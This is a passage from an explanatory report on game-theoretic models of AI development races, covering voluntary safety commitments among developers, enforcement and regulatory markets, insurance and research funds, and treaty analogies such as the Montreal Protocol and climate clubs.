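If the four stay Safe, they are certain to lose the prize and no longer cover the cost of their precautions. Racing gives each a one-in-five chance of the prize, so it is the better response even with a 60 per cent chance of losing everything. The threat to race is therefore believable in this model. A fifth developer that expects the others to carry it out would rather sign, because its payoff is 19.8 if it signs and 12.3 if it doesn't.

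But one refusal now makes five developers Unsafe instead of one. If their disasters are independent, the probability of at least one rises from 60 to 99 per cent. In the base model, a disaster harms only the developer that suffers it. If any disaster ruined all five, racing together would leave each with a 1 per cent chance of avoiding ruin and an average payoff of about 0.3. With so little to gain from racing, any member with an existing business to protect might well prefer to stay Safe. The outsider could anticipate this, race alone and expect a payoff of 60.4.

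Members could try to tolerate one outsider and race only if two or more refused. This kind of rule worked in the public goods game, where an agreement among five could do well with only four participants. In the race it works badly. If one counts only the prize and applies the test for risk-dominance to groups of five, the results are:

| Rule for the members | Members are risk-dominant over outsiders above a risk of |
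|---|---|
| Race if anyone refuses | 0.33 |
| Stay Safe with one outsider, race if there are more | 0.89 |
| Always stay Safe | 0.94 |

A single tolerated outsider wins the whole prize, worth 150 per round before the risk of disaster, while a full group of five Safe members splits a prize worth 100 per round. Members do better in fully committed groups, but not by enough to offset the outsider's advantage unless the outsider is very likely to fail.

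The strict rule keeps the limit at 0.33 whatever the group's size, which supports the expectation that the result for pairs extends to larger groups. But the rule produces safety only when everyone in the group signs. If 90 per cent of developers are willing to sign, a willing developer has a 90 per cent chance of a willing partner in a pair, but only a 66 per cent chance that all four partners in a group of five are willing. Signing may still spread through copying, because signers lose nothing in the groups that race. If a frontier industry has only one group, however, one developer determined not to sign is enough to start the race.

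The developers could not easily avoid this by signing separate agreements in pairs, because a company that trains one main model cannot vary its level of care from rival to rival. If it speeds up to keep pace with the outsider, it breaks its promise to the other members, unless the agreement allows for that.

### Other models of commitments in groups

Flores and Han later studied commitments in groups of five, but in a public goods game without a race. The strategy closest to a committed punisher signs the agreement, contributes if it takes effect, and contributes nothing otherwise. It leaves punishment to an institution. When the agreement requires many signatures, these players account for most of the cooperation. This supports the idea that signatories should make their restraint conditional, although withholding a contribution is a milder response than joining a dangerous race.

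They also find a cycle resembling the one in the race model. When the agreement needs all five signatures and the penalty is weak, cheats can replace honest signatories. Players who refuse to sign can then replace the cheats because they avoid the penalty, and honest signatories can replace the non-signers by cooperating among themselves. A strong enough penalty eliminates the cheats and stops the cycle. Rewarding signatories that keep their word produces high cooperation however many signatures the agreement requires.

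Agreements can also help firms coordinate on different choices. *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments* (2020) examines firms that choose between a high-benefit and a low-benefit technology, when competition makes it important that they don't all enter the same market. This is an easier problem than a race for a single prize, because the firms can do better by dividing the market than by racing each other.

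*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a model closer to frontier AI to show why promises among several developers need penalties. Three labs choose how much computing power to use to make their AI more capable, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the expected winnings of all three. If the labs promised to adopt the pace that was best for them jointly, each would still gain by speeding up again, because it would improve its own odds of winning while the others bore part of the added risk.

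In Gan's illustrative example, a lab that departed from the joint pace to arrive slightly earlier would gain about 2.7 per cent of its expected payoff per month of lead, after allowing for the added risk. A penalty would have to exceed this gain for each month of lead to remove the initial incentive to cheat.

### The case for letting developers choose

Voluntary commitments are attractive mainly because the regulator does not need to know the risk in advance. Han and colleagues point out that by the time people use a technology widely enough to reveal its risks, it may be too late to control it. A sanction on everyone can be right at a risk of 0.6 and wrong at 0.1, whereas the same rule for voluntary commitments gives the outcome developers prefer at both levels.

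Making safety commitments voluntary also allows useful risk-taking. A developer that openly refuses to promise safety can try a faster method, and if the danger is low, others can copy it. Han and colleagues worry that strict rules could discourage innovation and favour large companies over start-ups. They also consider refusals informative, because careful developers learn before the race which rivals intend to take risks.

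Voluntary commitments still require someone to learn the risk. In the model, developers copy strategies based on payoffs that already include the average losses from disasters, whereas real developers might copy a few outsiders that had been lucky. Developers' experience takes the place of a regulator's estimate of the risk, and it is a poor substitute when the first disaster could be catastrophic.

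If developers compared their total winnings from a single race instead of their payoffs per round, committed punishers would be risk-dominant over outsiders at any risk above 1 per cent. Voluntary commitments would then lead to much more safety than in the published results.

However, the model includes only the developers' payoffs, and people outside the race have no say in whether a developer signs. If a disaster would harm those people severely, letting developers refuse to sign could allow behaviour to continue that a regulator ought to stop.

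### What it takes to catch a cheat

The proposal assumes that someone sees broken promises and can punish them. In the model, a committed punisher sees its rival's first unsafe move and responds in the next round. Detection this early need not be certain to deter cheating. At a risk of 0.6, a developer facing a committed punisher earns 51 if it keeps its promise, 61 if it cheats undetected, and 1.7 if it cheats and is punished from the second round in a way that does little harm to the punisher. Cheating is then the better choice only if the chance of detection is below 17 per cent. At a risk of 0.35, near the bottom of the dilemma zone, cheating is the better choice if that chance is below 49 per cent.

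Late detection is much less useful. An undetected cheat finishes the race in 67 rounds. A punisher that loses little speed by punishing can still overtake the cheat if it discovers the cheating within the first 36 rounds. After that, the cheat's lead is too large and it wins despite being slower. If an institution instead takes 1 step per round from the cheat and nothing from its careful rival, the rival can still win if the cheating is discovered by about round 50.

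Developers can often hide their progress for a while because they may use their best models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that may restrain each other by threatening to race, without outside enforcement. When new capabilities stay hidden until deployment, a longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond. This makes restraint harder to sustain, even if both firms would suffer from a disaster.

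*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) similarly concludes that an agreement between two countries lasts only while each still has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. Cheaper monitoring and faster responses can make it last longer. The countries have less time when they are more alike, presumably because a small secret advance could then change who leads.

A promise must also be specific enough for others to tell whether a developer has broken it. Han notes that these race models treat development as either safe or unsafe. A real commitment might instead require a particular test before release, and a developer could run the test while ignoring a danger it did not cover. Broader promises would cover more dangers, but violations would be harder to prove.

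Han and colleagues acknowledge that penalties are essential, and that an international institution would probably have to enforce them because developers may be in different countries. They suggest damage to a cheat's public reputation as one possible punishment, and argue that legal contracts could ensure compliance without the extensive legal infrastructure needed to share out AI profits. However, the punishment in their model slows the cheat during the race, while a court would award damages only afterwards. To deter cheating in a race for a very large prize, the court would have to take back much of the winnings from a company that had just become dominant.

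## Paying for enforcement and for shared safety research

In most of the models so far that rely on an institution to punish cheats, developers get its services for free. A real inspectorate needs staff, computing power and legal backing, and it protects every careful developer, including those that paid nothing towards it. Enforcement is therefore a public good too. Second-order free-riders, which invest in safety but leave others to pay for enforcement, do better than developers that pay for both.

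### Personal punishment and a common fund

Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2010), in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*, compare two ways of paying for punishment. Five players each decide whether to contribute 1. Contributions triple, as in the earlier examples, but each is split among only the other four players, who get 0.75 each. If all five contribute, each nets 2, while a lone defector gets 3.

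Under peer punishment, each punisher fines every defector 0.7 after the game and spends 0.7 to do it. Suppose a group has three punishers, one contributor who never punishes, and one defector. The defector ends up with 0.9, less than the 2 it would have earned by contributing. Each punisher ends up with 0.55, and the contributor who doesn't punish ends up with 1.25.

Under pool punishment, players pay 0.7 into a fund before the game, as they might pay for a police force. Each defector is fined 0.7 for every player who paid. The fund can also be used to fine players who contribute to the good but not to the fund. The table shows what happens when four players pay into the fund and contribute to the good.

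| The fifth player | Each of the four | The fifth player |
|---|---|---|
| Pays and contributes | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Defects | 0.55 | 0.2 |
| Contributes without paying, and the fund allows it | 1.3 | 2 |
| Contributes without paying, and the fund fines it | 1.3 | −0.8 |

A fund that tolerates non-payers loses its members to second-order free-riding. It can avoid this because non-payers can be identified in advance. Peer punishers can't be told apart from second-order free-riders when everyone contributes, because there is nobody to punish. The fund's weakness is that its members must pay into it even when nobody defects, which leaves them with a net payoff of 1.3, compared with 2 for peer punishers.

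If players always copy whoever earns more and rarely experiment, fund members make up only a seventh of the population in the long run when the fund does not fine non-payers. Without those fines, peer punishers also win out over fund members. With them, fund members take over the population and displace peer punishers, which Sigmund and colleagues describe as trading efficiency for stability.

Both kinds of punishment emerge only if players can stay out of the game and earn a modest income elsewhere (1 in this model). When everyone has to take part, free-riders take over. A lone fund member among four defectors nets −1.7 while each defector nets 0.05, so nobody copies the fund member. Defectors earn nothing from one another, so players leave a population of defectors if they can, and a few willing players can then meet and start again.

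This is a serious problem for AI safety. Players who stay out in this model neither receive the public good nor suffer when others fail to provide it. AI developers cannot opt out of the risk that a rival causes a catastrophe, so the version with compulsory participation is the closer match. An existing fund could still deter a lone defector, as the table shows, but developers would need some other way to set it up.

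In *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods*, Sasaki, Uchida and Chen (2015) find that pool punishment rarely emerges in very large populations, even when players can stay out. They also find that a matching fund that rewards cooperation can get punishment started, and that the rewards disappear once punishment is established. In *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* (2012), a punishment fund is unsustainable if punishing all the free-riders costs more than its members have paid in. An inspectorate with only a few backers could therefore run out of money when many developers were breaking the rules.

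### How to pay a private regulator

Governments can solve the start-up problem by paying for enforcement from taxes, but then they must make sure the enforcers do the work. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies this second problem in regulatory markets, a proposal in which the government sets safety targets and AI companies must hire a licensed private regulator to show that they meet them.

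Each regulator in the model chooses whether to invest in good testing tools and staff. A high-quality regulator catches an unsafe company 60 per cent of the time but earns 1 less than a low-quality one, which catches nobody. Companies see which kind of regulator they have before deciding how careful to be.

This is the short race from the earlier sections, with a disaster risk of 0.6. When a high-quality regulator catches an unsafe company, it cuts that company's speed to half that of a careful one, which gives a careful rival a two-in-three chance of winning. The rival's overall chance then rises from zero to 40 per cent, and safe development can spread.

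The government wants regulators to be high-quality but cannot observe their quality directly. A flat fee would not help, because the low-quality regulator would collect it too. Bova and colleagues compare two alternatives, each worth 1.2 per company:

- A bounty pays the regulator only when it catches an unsafe company.
- A vigilant incentive pays the regulator by default, but the government takes the money back if the regulator misses unsafe behaviour.

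The table gives the regulator's profit under each.

| Companies' behaviour | Bounty: high quality | Bounty: low quality | Vigilant: high quality | Vigilant: low quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The most important case is the bottom row, where companies respond to a good regulator by behaving safely. The regulator then catches nobody, earns no bounty, and can't recover the cost of its tools. Regulators therefore stop investing, and the companies return to unsafe development. A bounty above 1.67 would make it profitable to investigate companies that are always unsafe, but regulators would still lose that income once the companies reformed.

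The vigilant incentive pays regulators for deterrence even when there is nobody to catch. It has to exceed the extra cost of being a high-quality regulator, which is 1 in this example. In the simulations, many regulators in the dilemma zone then become high-quality, whereas none do under the bounty.

Some regulators remain lax, however. If companies become safe out of habit and stop checking on their regulator, it can save money by lowering its standards, as the top row shows, and unsafe companies can then return. Regulators also stop investing when companies are unsafe regardless of what regulators do, because a good regulator keeps its payment only if it catches both competitors, which happens 36 per cent of the time. A payment above about 2.8 would keep regulators investing even then. Bova and colleagues advise against paying much more than necessary, because that leads to over-regulation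 when the risk is low.

For the same reason, Bova and colleagues prefer a regulatory market to a government regulator with the same detection rate. The government regulator would stop unsafe development throughout the dilemma zone, but would also slow companies down where the danger was small. The market's advantage shrinks for catastrophic risks. They find that over-regulation is no longer an important concern when AI companies do enough harm to everyone else. In that case, having a regulator that sometimes gives up looks like a weakness.

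The vigilant incentive also depends on someone checking the regulators. The table assumes that the government discovers every failure. If it discovered only some, a low-quality regulator facing companies that respond to its quality would often keep its fee of 1.2. The government would have to discover at least 83 per cent of failures to make good regulation the better choice, or half of them if the fee were 2. If a failure were discovered only through a disaster, taking back the fee would do little to make up for the harm.

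A developer cannot gain by staying out of this scheme as long as the government can bar developers that have no regulator from deploying their systems. Nobody can stop a developer that stays out from benefiting from the safety that other companies provide, but the government can keep it out of the market. This power would not restrain a developer that moved to another country or did its dangerous work before deployment.

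### Users who check

Users could give regulators another reason to enforce safety rules. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models users who decide whether to adopt an AI system, developers who decide whether to make it safe, and regulators who decide whether to enforce the rules. Regulators receive funding of 4 when users adopt the system, for example from a tax on sales. Enforcing the rules costs regulators 0.5, and punishing an unsafe developer costs them another 0.5.

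| Regulator's payoff | Developer is safe | Developer is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Enforces, and users adopt | 3.5 | 3 |
| Does not enforce, and users adopt anyway | 4 | 4 |
| Does not enforce, so users refuse to adopt | 0 | 0 |

When users adopt regardless, the regulator always does better by not enforcing, however severe the punishment for developers. A bounty above 1 changes this only while there are unsafe developers to catch. Alalawi and colleagues find that such a bounty can lead to a cycle in which regulators enforce, developers comply, regulators relax, and developers become unsafe again.

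Users who adopt AI only when the regulator has a good reputation remove the regulator's reward for laxity. The regulator then earns 3.5 by enforcing and 0 by not enforcing, even if every developer is already safe. But if enforcement costs 5 instead of 0.5, the regulator loses 1 by enforcing when developers are safe, so discerning users no longer give it enough reason to enforce. The cost of enforcement matters for frontier AI because evaluators must compete with developers for scarce experts and large amounts of computing power.

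Users also have to learn which regulators or products are reliable. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds commentators who can either investigate developers or regulators, or guess. A commentator's reputation rises or falls depending on whether the recommendation is correct. In this model, if users follow the advice, investigating is worthwhile when its cost is less than the chance of guessing wrongly multiplied by the reputation at stake. If users ignore the advice, a commentator who investigates bears that cost and gains nothing.

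*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users who deal with the same developer for ten rounds, and defines trust as checking less often. A developer earns 4 per round when a user adopts its system, and safe development reduces this by 0.5. With a penalty of only 0.1 for unsafe development, a developer whose users never check earns 3.5 per round if it is safe and 3.9 if it is unsafe. Users who check every round abandon an unsafe developer after the first, which lowers its average over the ten rounds to 0.39.

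Users who check also face a second-order problem. A user who trusts a safe developer without checking gets the full benefit, while one who checks bears the cost. If blind trust spreads, unsafe development becomes profitable again. With the same weak penalty, developers become fully safe when checking costs little. When a check costs 0.5, an eighth of the user's benefit from a safe product, safety rises and falls in cycles. When it costs 1, safety collapses and users eventually stop adopting the technology. A penalty larger than the cost of safety makes safe development stable even with trusting users. However, if unsafe AI harms users, a population that starts with low trust can stay that way.

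In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Mistral Large play the users, developers and regulators in the game of Alalawi and colleagues. Both models were more pessimistic than the theory predicts. In single-round games, making trust conditional on the regulator's reputation encouraged trust and safe development among GPT-4o agents, but led to low trust among Mistral agents. Since the payoffs were the same, this difference probably reflects the two models more than how regulators would behave.

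Discerning users help most against faults that harm the users themselves. They have much less reason to pay for checks on a risk that falls mostly on other people, and they cannot boycott a system that a developer uses only internally.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could make developers pay for shared research as well as for enforcement. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that developers underfund safety research because it has high upfront costs and much of the benefit goes to competitors. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the study.

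An insurer has an interest in preventing accidents because it pays for them. It can charge riskier developers more, inspect them, require precautions as a condition of cover, and fund safety research. But insurance also weakens a developer's motive to be careful, because someone else will pay for the damage. Trout calls the result a net regulatory effect if the insurer's efforts prevent more harm than the developer's reduced caution causes. Outside AI, some insurers have spread better safety practices, while others have underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged box-ticking.

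Trout recommends a narrow legal mandate to insure against catastrophic risks, which ordinary policies usually exclude. The mandate should encourage a single specialised insurer to form for the few major developers, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. A mutual could help fund shared research. In the linear public goods game, one developer gets back only 0.6 of each unit it spends on this research, whereas a mutual that bears the losses of all five developers gets back 3, so it has a reason to pay.

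Without a mandate, a developer could stay out of the mutual, saving the premiums and avoiding inspections, and still benefit from the mutual's published research and the lower risk at other companies. Trout does not expect such an insurer to form by default, and this incentive is one plausible reason. A mandate can keep developers from staying out if the government can stop uninsured ones from operating.

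A developer could also comply in name only by setting up a pure captive, an insurer that it owns and that covers nobody else. The risk would then stay inside the company, and no outsider would have a reason to inspect it or pay for research that helps its rivals. Trout would therefore bar pure captives.

A developer that joined the mutual and then hid its risks would be harder to deter. An insurer can refuse to pay when a policyholder breaks the terms, but that threat has little effect on a company that the disaster would bankrupt anyway. The mutual also has limited reason to prevent the largest losses. If it covers losses up to a fixed amount, it saves nothing by preventing damage above that amount, and after the worst catastrophes there might be nobody left to make a claim. Catastrophic risks therefore require other rules alongside insurance.

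### A research fund paid for by the racers

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a fund that does not need a government to compel payment. A neutral matchmaker helps laboratories find deals with one another, such as sharing computing power, data or technical discoveries that do not put them in direct conflict. The matchmaker charges a fee for each deal and spends the money on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.

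Suppose two laboratories are worth 100 each, and a deal would raise their combined value by 20. If they pay the matchmaker a fee of 4 and split the rest equally, each gains 8. They could negotiate directly, but Kapelko assumes that finding compatible assets, agreeing on intellectual property and checking compliance would usually cost more than the deal is worth. The laboratories therefore use the matchmaker as long as its fee is lower than both the gain from the deal and the cost of arranging it themselves.

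A laboratory that stays out still benefits from the research, but it gives up 8 for every deal it could have made. The scheme thus ties the research, whose benefits nobody can withhold, to deals that the matchmaker can withhold. A leading laboratory might refuse anyway, because an equal split helps a smaller rival proportionally more. If the two laboratories start at 150 and 50, a gross gain of 10 for each raises the leader's value by 7 per cent and the follower's by 20 per cent.

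Laboratories that have already met through the matchmaker might make their next deal in secret. Each would save at most 2, its half of the fee. If the matchmaker found out and excluded them, each would lose 8 in every later period, assuming one deal per period. For a laboratory that values each period at 90 per cent of the one before, the lost deals are worth 72. Kapelko compares this threat with the way diamond dealers enforce agreements within a small community where everyone expects to trade again.

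That expectation is weakest near the end of a race. In this example, the threat of exclusion fails only if a laboratory values the next period at less than a fifth of the present one. But a laboratory that believes it is about to win a decisive prize may care that little about future deals. The threat would then fail against the laboratory whose defection matters most, as it does in the short race.

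The size of the fee is an even bigger difficulty. Deals between laboratories speed up AI development and leave less time for safety research, so Kapelko sets the fee equal to the expected damage from this acceleration. If the deal in the example brought deployment forward by a year, and this raised the probability of disaster by 3.7 percentage points, the fee would be 3.7 per cent of the damage a disaster would cause. It would exceed the deal's gain of 20 if that damage were above about 540, which is less than three times the combined value of the two laboratories.

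When the risk is a global catastrophe, the correct fee could easily be too high for any laboratory to accept. That would be the right outcome, because the deal would do more harm than good, but the research fund would receive nothing. A lower fee would attract laboratories, but it would subsidise the acceleration it was supposed to offset.

Kapelko's model has a "Suicide Region", a range of conditions in which laboratories race even though the risk of disaster makes the expected result a loss. Kapelko proves that the fund would eliminate this region in finite time if the research did little to make AI more capable and deals continued at a steady minimum rate. The fee puts this continued participation in doubt.

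If too much of the research also speeds up AI development, more deals do not solve the problem, because each one can add more danger than safety. The fund would have to concentrate on work that Blomquist and colleagues consider separable from capabilities. They do not consider alignment research on advanced models separable, although it is the scheme's top funding priority.

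## Treaties whose outsiders still benefit

A country that stays out of a treaty to protect the ozone layer still benefits from that protection. Nobody can fine it for refusing to join, because a treaty binds only the states that accept it. Participation in such treaties varies. By 2009 every country had joined the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy ozone. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limits greenhouse gases, and Canada ratified it but later abandoned its target.

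### Why stable coalitions stay small

A group of signatories is a stable coalition if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. A treaty with such a membership is self-enforcing, meaning that it holds together without any outside authority. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) works out how large these groups can be. In the model, countries first decide whether to sign. The signatories then choose what is best for them as a group, and finally each outsider does what is best for itself. Barrett assumes that signatories keep their word, to see whether free-riding is still a problem without cheating.

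In one of Barrett's examples, cooperating costs a country 4 and gives each of five countries, itself included, a benefit of 3.

| Countries that cooperate | Each member nets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 5 | 11 | – |

Among five countries, a lone signatory would lose 1 by cooperating, so it doesn't cooperate. Two signatories gain by cooperating, and if one left, the other would stop cooperating and both would get nothing. A third country gets 6 by staying out and would get only 5 by joining. So two countries cooperate and three free-ride, although each would get 11 if all five cooperated.

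A treaty among all five would not last, because a country that left would get 12. The other four could threaten to stop cooperating, but they would each give up 8. Barrett assumes that countries can always renegotiate and drop a punishment that hurts them all, so the threat isn't credible.

The same reasoning applies to the linear public goods game used earlier. With five players who can each contribute 1, the size of the stable coalition is the smallest whole number above 5/r, where r is the multiplication factor.

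| r | Members of the stable coalition | Each member nets | Each outsider gets | Each would net if all five contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5 | 0.2 | – | 0.2 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 2 |

The coalition shrinks as cooperation becomes more valuable. At r = 1.2, four contributors would lose money, so one departure ends the treaty and the country that left loses its benefit too. At r = 3, the others keep cooperating after one leaves. In Barrett's most extreme example, all 150 countries cooperate, but each pays 149 for a benefit of 150. Linear payoffs are a special case, and under more general payoffs a large coalition can sometimes be stable even when the gains are large.

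Repeating the game doesn't help, however patient the countries are. Suppose a country cheats once and then makes amends by cooperating alone for a period. In the first example, each of the others gets 3 in that period. With only two countries, the cheated country prefers this to resuming cooperation immediately, which would give it 2. With three countries, resuming cooperation would give each of the other two 5, so they would rather forgive, and a country that expects to be forgiven has little reason not to cheat.

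The minimum participation clauses described earlier protect a treaty's first signatories from having to cooperate alone. In Barrett's model, the highest minimum that countries would stick to is the size of the stable coalition, here two. A clause requiring all five countries to join would not hold, because if one refused, the other four would rewrite it. Most treaties end up with more members than their minimum, so Barrett suspects that these clauses mainly help willing countries coordinate.

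### How the Montreal Protocol grew

The Montreal Protocol protects the ozone layer, which the OECD calls the classic example of a public good in *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). The first version required countries to halve their production and consumption of five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and aerosols, by 1998. It also froze production and consumption of three halons, used in fire extinguishers. Later meetings turned the cuts into complete phase-outs and added more chemicals.

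Twenty-four countries and the European Economic Community signed the protocol at the start. Under Article 16, it could take effect in January 1989 if at least 11 parties had ratified it and together accounted for two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption. The consumption requirement kept a group of small consumers from bringing it into force alone. By the end of 1988, according to a 1989 report by the executive director of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), 29 countries and the Community had ratified it, together accounting for 83 per cent of consumption. The OECD counted 163 ratifications in 1997. In 2009 the parties recorded in *Decision XXI/1* that they numbered 196, more than any earlier treaty had attracted.

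Outsiders faced trade restrictions. Article 4 required members to stop importing the original CFCs and halons from non-members in 1990 and to stop exporting to them in 1993. Members also had to list products that contained these chemicals, and any member that did not object to the list had to ban imports of the listed products from non-members. Members could not give new aid or export credit for equipment that would help a non-member make the chemicals. The OECD explains that from 1993 a member could no longer subtract its exports to non-members when calculating its consumption, so exporters had a reason to persuade their customers to join.

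Poorer countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person had ten extra years to comply, and richer members could somewhat exceed their own production limits to supply them. *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking* describes how a Multilateral Fund, financed by national pledges, helped these countries over several decades to buy substitutes and learn to use them safely. UNEP (2014) reported that by 2014 the world had phased out more than 98 per cent of 96 ozone-depleting substances.

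### A private benefit in place of the public one

In terms of the earlier public goods model, the restriction factor ψ for the ozone layer is 1, since outsiders benefit from it as much as members do. The protocol's members restricted trade with outsiders instead. A country outside the treaty was still protected from ultraviolet light but lost suppliers of CFCs and customers for its refrigerators.

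In Barrett's five-country example, a country gains 1 by staying out of the treaty, however many others cooperate. Suppose trade restrictions also make an outsider lose trade worth 0.4 for each member, while members lose nothing. With two members, the outsider loses 0.8, which is too little to make it join. With three, it loses 1.2, so it does better by joining. With four, no member would gain by leaving and the fifth country would want to join, so a treaty requiring at least four members would reach full membership. This minimum does more here than it did without trade restrictions, because it ensures that the penalty is large from the first day. Montreal's two-thirds rule could work in the same way.

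Barrett credits the threat of trade sanctions with deterring countries from free-riding on the protocol. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2022), in *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy*, found that countries that opened their trade tended to ratify the protocol's amendments faster. This fits Barrett's explanation, though countries may have done both for the same reason. Brack reports that some negotiators saw the restrictions mainly as a way to get countries to join, while others thought their main purpose was to stop factories from moving to non-members and that wider membership was a side effect.

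The ozone problem was also easier than most. Barrett argues that a ban was worth so much more than it cost that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country had acted. This corresponds to the linear game with r larger than the number of players, and it leaves little free-riding among rich countries to deter. The harder tasks were to make a ban attractive to poorer countries and to keep production from moving to them. Some large American companies were also developing and patenting substitutes, and stood to profit if the old chemicals disappeared sooner. The trade restrictions may therefore have needed to supply only the last and smallest part of the incentive.

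### Kyoto and the offers that nobody matched

The Kyoto Protocol also had a minimum participation clause, but it didn't restrict trade with outsiders. Under it, industrialised countries were to cut emissions by about 5 per cent on average in 2008–12. Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a climate treaty has to attract countries, make them comply and require large cuts, all at the same time, and that Kyoto did none of these. After the United States declined to ratify, Canada and Japan insisted on generous credit for the carbon that their land and forests absorb, so the treaty kept members by weakening their obligations. In 2005, Canada's emissions were still 25 per cent above their 1990 level, while its target was 6 per cent below that level. Pomerleau (2020) notes in *Potential Challenges to a Climate Club* that the later Paris Agreement has no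 penalty for leaving either.

European governments repeatedly tried conditional promises, which do well in some of the models described earlier. In 1992 the European Community offered to adopt a carbon and energy tax if other rich countries did the same. They refused, and it dropped the tax. Before Kyoto it offered a 15 per cent cut in emissions on similar terms, but accepted 8 per cent. In 2007 the European Union promised to cut emissions by 20 per cent whatever others did, and by 30 per cent if the United States and other industrialised countries did so too. Barrett, writing the following year, saw little in this history to suggest that the 2007 promise would work. Such a promise gives another country a reason to act only if the extra cuts it would bring are worth more to that country than its own cuts would cost, and a single country's share of the benefit from slower climate change is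 small.

### Nordhaus's climate club

In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) proposes adding the missing penalty. Club members would agree on a minimum carbon price, which companies pay for each ton of carbon dioxide they emit, and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. A tariff based only on the carbon emitted in making each product would miss most emissions. The United States, for example, exports less than 1 per cent of its electricity, so such a tariff would hardly affect its coal-fired power stations.

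Nordhaus simulated 15 regions that each join a climate treaty only if joining serves their own interests. The model covers four carbon prices and tariffs from 0 to 10 per cent. Its test of stability is stricter than Barrett's because it requires that no group of regions, of any size, can gain by changing sides together. Without a tariff, no region joined at any of the four carbon prices.

| Carbon price per ton | Emissions cut if every region joins | What the tariff achieves |
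|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | All possible gains at 3% or more |
| $25 | 18% | All possible gains at 3% or more |
| $50 | 36% | Nearly all possible gains at 5% or more |
| $100 | 72% | Very little except at the highest tariffs; some regions stay out even at 10% |

The club fails at a target carbon price of $100 because cutting emissions becomes much more expensive while the penalty for staying out does not grow. At medium tariffs, so many regions choose to pay the tariff rather than join that the global average carbon price is lower with a $100 target than with a $50 target.

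Nordhaus illustrates the incentives using the United States, assuming a carbon price of $25 and that all other high-income countries are already in the club. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

| | United States joins | United States stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% tariff | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

Most of the gain comes from the 36.7 billion in tariffs that the United States would collect from countries still outside. That income would disappear as those countries joined. Even without it, the United States would lose less by joining (1.2 billion) than by staying out (8.6 billion).

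The simulations assume that outsiders do not retaliate with tariffs. Nordhaus proposes amending international trade law to permit the club's tariffs and forbid retaliation. This would be difficult, because the countries most likely to face the tariffs would have to accept the amendment or somehow be bound by it. In the American example, retaliation would have to cost more than 44 billion dollars a year to make joining a mistake, but a trade war between large economies might well spread beyond the original dispute. Nordhaus considers the danger to the trading system serious enough that countries should form a club only if the climate benefits clearly justify it.

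Another objection is that members might not carry out the threat. Sanctions usually hurt the country that imposes them, and Barrett warns that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy. Nordhaus replies that a small tariff instead benefits the country that levies it, at the exporter's expense. The simulations also provide some support for the tariff's legitimacy. With modest carbon prices and tariffs, even regions that stay out and pay the tariff generally do better than they would with no club, because they benefit from the members' cuts. The exceptions are mostly South Africa and the region Nordhaus calls Eurasia, whose economies emit a lot of carbon for what they produce.

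A threat of this kind worked in a dispute over steel. The United States imposed tariffs on steel imports in 2002, and the World Trade Organization ruled against them. The European Union then prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a contested state in the coming presidential election. The United States withdrew its tariffs in late 2003, shortly before the European ones were due to begin. Barrett points out that the United States probably found it worthwhile to break the rules because the penalty took so long to arrive.

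Nordhaus's model also assumes that each extra ton of emissions does the same damage. If there were a threshold beyond which damage became unlimited, many combinations of countries could keep the world below it. Nordhaus expects agreements in that case to be unstable when several countries enter or leave at once. An agreement to prevent an AI catastrophe might have this problem from the start.

### What could play the part of trade for AI

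Two schemes described earlier tie shared safety to a private benefit. The regulatory market of Bova and colleagues offers market access, and Kapelko's proposal offers deals between laboratories. Access to chips and cloud computing could serve the same purpose if the companies that supply them, or their governments, took part in the agreement.

Withholding some of these benefits would deter defection in a race better than withholding others. In the earlier five-player example with a prize of 10, a lone defector gains 8.4, so losing access to a market would deter it only if that access were worth more than 8.4. A larger prize would require a larger market, and Nordhaus's club has the same difficulty at $100 a ton. Withholding chips could deter a defector whatever the size of the prize, but only if it put the defector behind the members, so that it could not win. If the restriction only removed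 the defector's lead, all five would share the prize and the defector would get 4.4, still slightly more than the 4 it would get by joining. If the defector fell behind, it would get 2.4.

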